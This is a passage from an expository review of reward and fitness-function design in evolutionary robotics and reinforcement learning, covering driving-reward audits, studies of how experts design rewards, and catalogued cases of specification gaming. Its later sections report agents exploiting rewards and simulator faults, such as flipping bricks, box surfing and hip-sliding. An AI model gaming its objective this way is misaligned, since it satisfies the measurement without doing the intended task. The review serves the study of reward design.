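In 1998, Jakobi evolved an eight-legged robot using an extremely detailed fitness function. The function rewarded the robot for going forward when its sensors detected nothing, turning when they detected an obstacle on one side, and backing up when its bumper touched something. Evolution still had to find suitable leg movements, which took 3,500 generations, but Jakobi had already decided how the robot should respond to obstacles. Nelson and colleagues describe this as a roundabout way of programming the robot. They conclude that for truly complex behaviour, behavioural and incremental functions mainly optimize strategies that people designed.

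A function that rewards only success avoids this but suffers from the bootstrap problem, which gets worse with every step the task requires. Suppose a foraging robot has to find an object, pick it up, find the nest and drop the object there. If a random controller has a 1 in 100 chance of managing each step, only 1 in 100 million will manage all four. Much of the surveyed work used populations of 20 to 100 controllers, and most tasks took 20 to 300 generations. A run with 100 controllers and 300 generations would test only 30,000 controllers, so without some partial reward it would almost certainly never produce a success.

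A detailed fitness function can also stop guiding selection late in training. Nelson and colleagues report that fitness usually levels off in later generations, when the function can no longer distinguish between controllers. One obstacle-avoidance function in the survey, used by Nehmzow in 2002, scores a robot by the share of time its proximity sensors detect nothing. Under the formula given in the survey, a robot parked in open space gets the maximum score. Once every robot keeps clear of the walls, one that also explores scores no higher than the rest.

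In the surveyed work, more complex behaviours were not associated with more detailed fitness functions. The most complex behaviours combined three or four sub-behaviours. One robot picked up pegs and dropped them outside an arena, another visited three places in a set order, and teams of robots searched a maze for each other's goals. Nolfi's peg-collecting robot (1997) needed a very elaborate scoring procedure that allowed only one overall strategy, but the other two projects used functions containing relatively little knowledge of the solution. Many robots that only avoided obstacles had complicated functions.

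Few studies compare fitness functions directly. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2000) evolved box-pushing robots with four different functions. The simplest function, which also contained the least knowledge of the solution, worked best. It was the distance the box moved minus half the final distance between the box and the robot. Nelson and colleagues caution that the comparison lacked the statistical strength to support a general rule.

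Nelson and colleagues are more optimistic about aggregate functions. Projects using these functions, or others with little built-in knowledge, had succeeded at all the common tasks in the field. They take this success as evidence that many arguments for complicated functions were unsound, at least for simple tasks. The evidence is strong for walking. Gomi and Ide (1998) scored a walking robot on its strides, balance, motor currents and how often its belly scraped the floor. But Earon and colleagues (2000) scored a six-legged robot only on the distance it walked on a treadmill, and it had a working gait after 23 generations.

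Distance walked is an unusually helpful measure of success. If two robots twitch their legs at random, one may move a centimetre and the other two, so selection can favour the second from the start. All ten projects that the survey lists as aggregate used a graded quantity of this kind, such as distance, speed or height, and none gave credit only for completing a task with several steps. Their success is therefore weak evidence that aggregate functions would work for tidying a room, where the result has no such natural scale.

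### Ways to get evolution started

One solution is to change the fitness function in stages. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) wanted a camera-guided robot to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. They first rewarded it for moving away from the wall opposite the target, then for approaching a single target, and finally for approaching the triangle while staying away from the rectangle. Twenty generations on each function were enough. However, the designer has to know which skills to teach and in what order, and Nelson and colleagues warn that this may be impossible to work out for a hard task.

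Designers can instead keep the fitness function simple by changing the training conditions. Nakamura (2000) scored a simulated peg-carrying robot only on how quickly it finished. Robots began training with the peg already in the gripper, so they only had to reach the edge and drop it. Later they started with the peg in front of them, and finally from random positions. The strategy was built into the starting positions rather than the function, since Nakamura had to know the last steps of the solution to choose them. Nolfi's elaborate scoring had produced robots that did almost the same job in over 90% of attempts, including on a real robot, whereas Nakamura's robots worked only in simulation.

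This method can also fail. When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in their battery arena from the start, the robot did not learn to reach the charger regularly. They then tried waiting until it had learned to find the charger before adding the obstacles. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots still reached the charger from very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada wrote that this raised a serious question about how well their method would cope with harsher environments.

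Competition between evolving robots makes a task harder over time without a designer planning each stage. Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved predator and prey robots together, scoring the prey on how long it avoided contact and the predator on how soon it made contact. Both populations became competent within about 25 generations, but their performance then rose and fell in cycles instead of improving steadily. A score that depends on the opponent can rise because the opponent has got worse. Nolfi and Floreano reduced the cycling by keeping a "hall of fame" of earlier champions as opponents.

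Nelson, Grant and colleagues, in *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness* (2003), combined competition with a starting score. Their robots played capture the flag in a maze, where a team wins when one of its robots gets close to the other team's goal. Each controller played two games per generation and received

$$F=\begin{cases}3,\ 1\ \text{or}\ 0.5 & \text{for two wins, a win and a draw, or a win and a loss}\\[2pt] -\alpha\max(0,\,D-d)-s-m & \text{if it won neither game}\end{cases}$$

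Here d is the distance covered by the team's best robot, D is half the longest dimension of the maze, and α sets the size of the penalty for falling short. The term s penalizes getting stuck, and m penalizes sending the motors impossible commands. The starting score is never above zero, so a controller that wins a game always outranks one that doesn't. Only the better half of the population reproduced, so once half the controllers could win, the starting score no longer affected selection.

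In one run, no controller in the random first generation won a game, even in the easiest maze. By the 25th generation, the population was winning often enough to move to a harder maze. Another population trained only in the hardest maze, where no controller won both its games until after the 100th generation. The researchers then tested the best controller from each of four populations in 240 games against a controller they had programmed by hand. Two won a modest majority, one from a population trained on progressively harder mazes and one from a population trained only in the hardest. Increasing the difficulty gradually therefore had no clear advantage, although two populations per method is a very small sample.

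The starting score seems to have solved the bootstrap problem here, but Nelson, Grant and colleagues did not report a population evolved without it, so its contribution is unknown. It also relied on the game requiring a robot to cover ground before it can find a goal. For tidying a room, an equally safe starting score might reward touching objects, which would leave nearly all of the task unsolved.

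### Failures that nobody published

Nelson and colleagues remark that most failed attempts have probably gone unpublished. Nearly every project in their survey produced a working controller, so we can't use the survey to estimate how often hand-written functions fail. We can't use it to rank the seven classes by success rate either, because the projects differ in robots, tasks and algorithms. The survey recommends a version of the capture-the-flag method, which two of its three authors had worked on.

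The survey treats the fitness function as the main limit on what robots could learn. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it against the alternative that evolution needed far more trials. Ebner and Zell (1999) spent about 200 hours evolving obstacle avoidance over 50 generations on a full-sized robot. Researchers have since trained humanoid robots with reinforcement learning in simulation, though designers still usually tune the rewards by hand. Lack of computing power probably partly explains why evolved robots managed only three or four sub-behaviours, a limit that no longer applies to robot learning as a whole.

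Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, later classified additions to a fitness function by their purpose. A *goal refiner* adds a requirement and so changes which controller is best, whereas a *process helper* is meant to speed up the search without changing the best controller. Either can be task-specific, meaning it uses knowledge of how to solve the task, or task-agnostic.

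This separates two uses of a designer's knowledge that the survey's single scale combines. A designer who rewards straight driving because passengers dislike swerving is refining the goal, and may well want that knowledge in the score. If the reward is there only because driving straight seems likely to help a robot get around, it is meant to help the search, and it will do harm if the best route is winding. A process helper, as Doncieux (2014) defines it, need only be intended to leave the best solution unchanged, and the bicycle rider's bonus shows that it can change the best solution anyway.

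Doncieux and Mouret found that researchers had recently proposed many task-agnostic process helpers. Rewarding controllers for behaving differently from one another, for example, requires no knowledge of the solution. Other researchers have done without a formula. In the Twitch Plays Robotics project, which *Evolutionary robotics* describes, a crowd watched simulated robots, and the viewers' judgments served as the fitness function.

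## Audits of published driving rewards and studies of experts designing rewards

The survey of evolutionary robotics could not show how often hand-written scores fail, because researchers rarely publish their failures. Auditing published reward formulas partly avoids this problem. Anyone can calculate the score for a good drive, a crash or a parked car without training anything, and can spot a flaw in the formula even if the car in the paper drove well.

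Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they could find from the top robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected driving venues. For ten arbitrarily chosen papers, they reconstructed the whole learning problem, mostly by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten had fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trial.

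### Eight checks on a reward

The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward is flawed, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, not just a result | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | One drive is plainly better than another but scores lower | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
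| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores parking at a crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 testable rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained cars keep misbehaving in a way that raises their score | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same thing, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill | No count |
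| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until one learner did well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the learning problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The 13 papers that used shaping rewarded or penalized driving habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. One penalized having the turn signal on. These habits usually, but not always, go with good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

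Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe, although the theorem on potential-based shaping was about 20 years old. Only Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who trained a car in a racing game, discussed the harm that shaping can do. They reported that the car missed the best racing line partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgment, and Knox and colleagues did not count two borderline papers among the 13.

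### A crash that outscores staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two drives that are easy to rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards (collisions were impossible in the tenth task), and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

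One of the seven is the reward that Dosovitskiy and colleagues published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for veering completely into the other lane. On a 1 km trip at 60 km/h, a car that swerves and crashes halfway therefore loses about 2 points for the accident, as many as it earns for two metres of progress. Its score is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

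| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a town (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Going round a roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Overtaking on a motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Turning at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, the audit's appendix prints −516 for the crash. The reward formula gives −2,342, which is also the value that reproduces the audit's final result.)

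These estimates rest on assumptions about trip lengths and speeds. Knox and colleagues also assumed near-perfect driving up to the crash, which raises the crashing car's total reward. The margins in the first three rows are so wide that these assumptions hardly matter there. Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, but discounting would not have improved the results, because at a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, which the CARLA team probably used, a penalty 30 seconds away shrinks to 5% of its size.

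One of the seven failures is the racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Excluding it leaves six failures out of eight.

The completed trip scores highest in every row of the table, so a car that could always avoid collisions would do so. The scores therefore don't imply that the cars learned to crash on purpose. A crash also ends the trial, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the trip. This hidden penalty strongly discourages collisions early in the trip but shrinks as the car nears its destination. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes five metres from the goal loses about 7 points out of 1,003.

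The rewards that passed this check can fail in other situations. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, draw on the audit to warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score higher by hitting it than by waiting. The crowd-driving reward, for example, deducts 1 point per second and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second. Hitting the obstacle at a crawl loses about 500 points, the same as waiting for 8 minutes and 20 seconds, but it also ends the trial, which stops further deductions.

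The review by Abouelazm and colleagues found further flaws in later and overlapping papers. A dozen papers gave the same penalty for every collision, whether the car scraped a post at walking pace or hit a pedestrian at speed. Nine left out comfort entirely. Some measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could earn reward while driving away from its destination. The reviewers found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort. They did not score test drives, so the review gives no failure rate to compare with the audit's seven out of nine.

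### How many crashes a reward tolerates

A reward can rank the crash below the parked car and still be far too lenient. To measure how lenient, Knox and colleagues ask how reliable a car has to be before sending it out scores as well as leaving it parked. If p is the chance of completing a trip and every failed trip ends in a crash halfway, the break-even point, which they call the *indifference point*, satisfies

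$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{completed}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose trips are 10 km long, a completed trip earns 100 and a collision costs 60. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 for the distance and loses 60, so it scores −10, while a parked car scores 0. Setting 100p − 10(1 − p) equal to 0 gives p = 1/11. The car breaks even if it completes one trip and crashes on the other ten. Over those 11 trips it drives 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 km, which is 6 km per collision. Any car that does better than this outscores a parked one.

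If the penalty is only 40, the halfway crash scores +10. A car that crashes on every trip still outscores a parked car, so there is no break-even point. Seven of the nine published rewards likewise have no break-even point.

The other two have break-even points, but low ones. The junction reward, from Isele and colleagues (2018), breaks even at about five completed turns per crash, or 0.11 km per collision. The crowd-driving reward, from Cai and colleagues (2019), breaks even at about 25 completed trips per crash, or 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 drives per collision by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, sending out a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as such a driver would score higher than not sending it out.

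The comparison is rough because the human figures count only police-reported crashes and cover ordinary roads, whereas the two simulated tasks have a hazard every 20 to 40 metres. But a 2,000-fold gap would still be large if the comparison were off by a wide margin, and one crash per 25 trips would be alarming on any road.

A designer might reply that the low penalties are deliberate. Early in training, a car crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. In the example above, matching the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 km per collision would take a penalty of 20,000, or 200 times the reward for a full trip. With a collision penalty of 60, a beginner that completes one trip in ten averages +1 per trip, so it keeps driving and can improve. With a penalty of 20,000, it averages about −17,900, so staying parked is much better.

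Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. Designers can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well. They can also fix the true reward at the right level of safety and treat leniency as temporary shaping, starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its full value as the car improves. This lets the penalty depend on how well the car currently drives without changing the definition of good driving. The argument is convincing in principle, but the audit did not test it, and they list a demonstration as future work.

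The designer still has to find the full value, and Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone would cost $11.60, which a designer could weigh against fuel and passengers' time. Other attributes are harder to price. If progress is the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

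### Design by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards, and all eight described much the same process. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the result, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until the car drove acceptably.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same habit outside driving. They surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities who had all designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Twelve had most recently worked on a robotics task. Fifteen had started from someone else's reward function, which is one way a flawed formula can spread.

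Seven of the 24 participants said they had seen a trained agent exploit a loophole in the reward and had changed the reward to close it. This is one of the few figures on how often designers run into reward hacking, but it comes from a small group of volunteers, some of whom worked on games or toy problems.

Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error explains why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, since designers would have noticed and removed them. They see nothing wrong with using it to tune a separate shaping term, or with correcting the reward when a robot's behaviour reveals something the designer forgot to specify. But they worry about designers who adjust the definition of the task itself until one particular learner does well on it, because the resulting reward may suit only that learner.

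### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfit if it does better than another reward with the learner the designer tested, but worse across the wider range of learners and settings that people might use.

They looked for it in Hungry Thirsty, a version of the food-and-water grid world that Singh and colleagues had used to search for the best reward. The task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and a thirsty agent still cannot eat. In this version, walls block some moves, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, and an episode lasts 200 steps.

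Each reward function in this experiment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each reward using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm, repeated the training, and compared the two rankings of the rewards.

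The rankings had little in common. Booth and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another in one setting has only about a 53% chance of beating it in the other. Agents trained with one reward stayed fed for about 6 steps per episode with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 with a factor of 0.8.

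Changing the algorithm also changed how the rewards ranked. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 handwritten rewards. The correlation between two algorithms' rankings was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs, and 0.25 for the sixth. The reward with the largest gap kept agents fed for 46 steps per episode under one algorithm and almost none under another. When Booth and colleagues repeated that comparison 30 times, the averages were about 28 and 3 steps, so chance explained only part of the original gap.

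Noise probably weakened the correlations too, because each reward's average came from ten agents. The rankings also include thousands of poor rewards that no designer would choose. Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials for each of the best rewards, and in 16 of 18 comparisons the winner in one setting beat a top reward from another setting.

Both exceptions involve the same reward, which gave −0.05 for every hungry step and 0.5 for every fed one. It had won at a discount factor of 0.99, and it matched the winner at 0.5 and beat the winner at 0.8. This reward ignores thirst, and because every episode lasts 200 steps, its total ranks finished runs exactly as the task metric does. So the reward that transferred best between discount factors was a rescaled copy of the metric, with no added guidance on how to succeed. I wouldn't treat this as a general rule, because the same reward clearly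 lost when the learning rate changed, and Singh and colleagues had found that a penalty for thirst helped in their version of the world.

### Thirty experts and one small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. To count as experts, participants needed research experience with reinforcement learning or an in-depth course on it. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. The first 12 struggled on a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4-by-4 one.

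Booth and colleagues tested whether each reward encoded the task by computing the best policy for it directly, so that failures could not be blamed on the learning algorithm. A reward passed if that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the task metric did. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed in at least one layout, although the instructions asked for one that worked in all of them. Some of these failures may be due to a poor choice of discount factor, because the test used the one each participant chose.

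The evidence that participants overfit their rewards is weaker. Booth and colleagues retrained every reward that a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfit if one of the participant's earlier rewards beat it by a set margin under any of the three. By that definition, 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfit. The other eight were excluded because they had tried only one reward or submitted one that failed even the easy layouts. The margin was equivalent to only 4 steps per 200-step episode, and for a participant with four rewards, any one of nine comparisons could count as overfitting. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the figure fell to 11 of 24 (46%). Neither measure checks that the final reward was the best one for the participant's own algorithm, so some of these participants may have simply chosen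 badly.

### Judging states one at a time

Booth and colleagues also asked participants to think aloud, and 25 of the 30 designed their rewards by judging how good each state was. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which they considered the worst. Because they thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty.

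This is a reasonable ranking of single moments, but the algorithm adds up their rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a good trip, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for ten steps (10 × 1) and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1), for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 on nine steps out of ten and −1 on the tenth. That averages 0.17 per step, so the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking forever and never eat.

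Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always prevent mistakes. One participant explained that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

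Booth and colleagues conclude that judging states separately was the main cause of the invalid rewards. The arithmetic shows how this can make a reward invalid, but they did not compare people who designed rewards in different ways. At least nine participants who judged states separately still wrote valid rewards.

A practical remedy is to choose rewards whose total has a plain meaning. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a robot that should reach a goal quickly. If it gets −1 per step until it arrives, its total is the negative of the time taken. If it gets 1 for each step towards the goal, its total counts those steps, so the robot can again gain reward by shuttling back and forth. Knox advises designers to write the true reward first, add any shaping as a separate function, and plot both totals during training. If the shaped total keeps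 rising while the true one falls, the shaping is doing harm.

### Later studies of designers

Hungry Thirsty is a tiny world with a known task metric. Tidying rooms offers neither advantage, so people designing rewards for a robot that does it could well make more mistakes than the 30 experts did. But they would have more than an hour, and colleagues to check their work.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a tool that compares how a person ranks a set of runs with how a reward ranks them. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would rather leave it parked. The safe drive, the parked car, the crash and the risky car form six pairs. The person and the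 reward agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the alignment score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

In the study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the 4-by-4 Hungry Thirsty world. When they saw only the formulas and a ranked set of 12 runs, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the alignment score, and 95% with an added chart. The comparison somewhat favours the tool, because Muslimani and colleagues picked reward pairs that were likely to mislead people and generated the ranking from the task metric, so it contained none of the errors a human expert would make. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have since used the same score in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* to judge learned rewards, including one for motorway driving.

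Knox worked on the audit, the expert study and both alignment papers, so these studies are not fully independent. A replication by an unconnected group would be very useful.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found more encouraging results among people with no AI training. In simple tasks, participants specified rewards about as accurately as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. But the standard for a correct reward was much looser than in Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues counted a reward as correct if the intended behaviour was among the best-scoring ones, even if other behaviours scored just as well. Under that definition, a reward of zero for everything is correct for any task, and they treat the vagueness of such a reward as a separate fault.

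## Recorded cases of robots exploiting their reward

For a long time, researchers shared stories of agents exploiting their rewards only by word of mouth, but three collections have now recorded many of them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 that researchers submitted after a call on mailing lists. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduced a running list that then had about 60 examples. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Many of the cases in these collections involve games or language models, but each collection includes some robots.

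Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment where the agent learns, but admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Many of the robot cases are hard to classify because they could be fixed in more than one way.

### A measurement that fits the wrong behaviour

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when its only reward was 1 for stacking the bricks, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate steps, such as grasping the brick.

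In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues explain only that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as one for stacking and say it measured the height of the brick's underside. If the bricks are 2 cm tall, the underside of a correctly stacked brick is 2 cm above the table. Flipping a brick upside down on the table raises its underside at least as high and is much easier than stacking it.

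Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues' published reward is simpler. It gives 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, a height it can reach only if the arm is holding it.

Another version of the reward led the arm to pick up the brick and never stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the published values, holding the brick up earns at least 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1 per step. If placing the brick takes ten unrewarded steps, the arm loses 2.5 at the 0.25 rate, which it would recover within four steps of finishing the stack. Stacking is still the better behaviour, but until the arm finishes a stack, it only receives less reward for trying. The robot at the wall was stuck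 for much the same reason.

Popov and colleagues eventually taught the arm to stack with a five-part reward. They also managed with only the plain reward of 1 for stacking by starting each trial at a random point along a successful attempt, so the arm often began close to a finished stack. Every training run then succeeded within a million steps. However, the successful attempts came from a controller that could already stack the bricks.

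Changing a fitness function can also create a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues describe how Krcah evolved simulated creatures, including their bodies, to jump as high as possible. The first fitness function was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures jumped, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how high the creature lifted the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked off, toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved the score almost tenfold without any jumping.

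### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they used a simulator to build in advance a library of gaits that a damaged robot could quickly try. The gaits differed in how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and an evolutionary algorithm looked for the fastest gait for every combination of contact times.

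The team assumed that no gait could exist for the combination in which all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It still counted as never using its feet because the measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second to judge only the settled gait. The score did not require the robot to stay upright. Lehman and colleagues class the gait as an unexpected but valid solution and report no fix.

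In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) collected gaits for a simulated humanoid in a similar way. The reward combined forward progress, stability and low energy use. In the usual version of this task, a trial ends when the humanoid's torso drops below a set height. This cutoff saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the good steps before it.

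The team told Dharna and colleagues that it had removed the cutoff to see what gaits would appear. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet rarely touched the ground. The result showed how much the cutoff had constrained the humanoid's gait.

Suppose walking earns a reward of 1 per step over a trial of 1,000 steps, and sliding on the hips earns 0.6. If a humanoid drops to its hips after ten steps, the cutoff ends the trial with a total of 10. Without the cutoff, the humanoid can slide for the remaining steps and finish with 604. The cutoff was therefore part of the definition of walking, although it looks like a technical convenience, just as ending the trial acted as a hidden penalty for crashing in the driving papers. Restoring the cutoff prevents hip-sliding but also rules out crawling, which may be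 the best way through a low tunnel.

The starting conditions of a trial can make its reward exploitable. In 1994 Sims evolved simulated creatures to move over land and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of limbs and moved by falling over, and some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims kept the same speed measure but gave each creature time to settle before scoring began.

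Evolution produced the elbow-walking robot, and reinforcement learning helped produce the hip-sliding humanoid. Dharna and colleagues take such similarities as evidence that reward hacking does not depend on one kind of algorithm. However, the two cases are less independent than they seem, because both teams deliberately searched for gaits with every possible amount of foot contact.

### Faults in the simulator

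In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The agents had simple round bodies that did not represent any real robot. At each step of the main game, the hiders earned 1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite.

Agents trained to play hide-and-seek found ways around the intended game, even though it is hard to think of a score that fits the game better. In an early version with no boundaries, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside it.

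Over roughly the next 110 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place at the edge of the arena. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it had not known its environment allowed some of the agents' strategies.

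Box surfing was possible because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, even when it was not standing on the ground. If it was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too. A real robot standing on a box has only the box to push against, so it could not travel this way. The exploit came from the rule for how agents move, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. In another case, the hiders did exploit the simulated physics by pushing a ramp into a corner at a precise angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

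Baker and colleagues left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well as the ramps. This defence was incomplete, probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box. Designers training a controller for a real robot would have to change the movement rule.

In Cheney and colleagues' simulations of soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by updating less often for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution came to favour tiny bodies that exploited this shortcut. Their lowest cells sank into the floor between updates, and the simulator corrected the overlap by pushing them back out, which made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers set a larger minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

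Faults in a fitness function can hide dangerous behaviour. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to control the braking cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software reached nearly perfect scores almost at once. It applied so much force that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, and the fitness function scored this as a perfectly gentle landing.

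### A circuit that picked up the radio

Using real hardware avoids simulator faults, but anything else in the room can then affect the score. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a board of programmable switches and transistors. The task was to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set an oscillator's timing.

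The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable signal, for getting close to 25 kHz and for keeping the frequency steady. The evolved circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an antenna, and the circuit amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating its own wave.

Each measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. Bird and Layzell had rewarded even weak or noisy signals to give evolution somewhere to start, a standard answer to the bootstrap problem, but in this case the reward favoured amplifiers. Dharna and colleagues do not report a fix, but longer measurements, or a test in a room without computers, would probably have exposed the problem.

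Lehman and colleagues describe a related experiment by Thompson, who evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson switched off parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, performance dropped. The fitness function had never tested the circuit under other conditions. A robot arm trained in one laboratory could similarly come to depend on the lighting there or the friction of a particular table.

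### Judging a reward together with its setting

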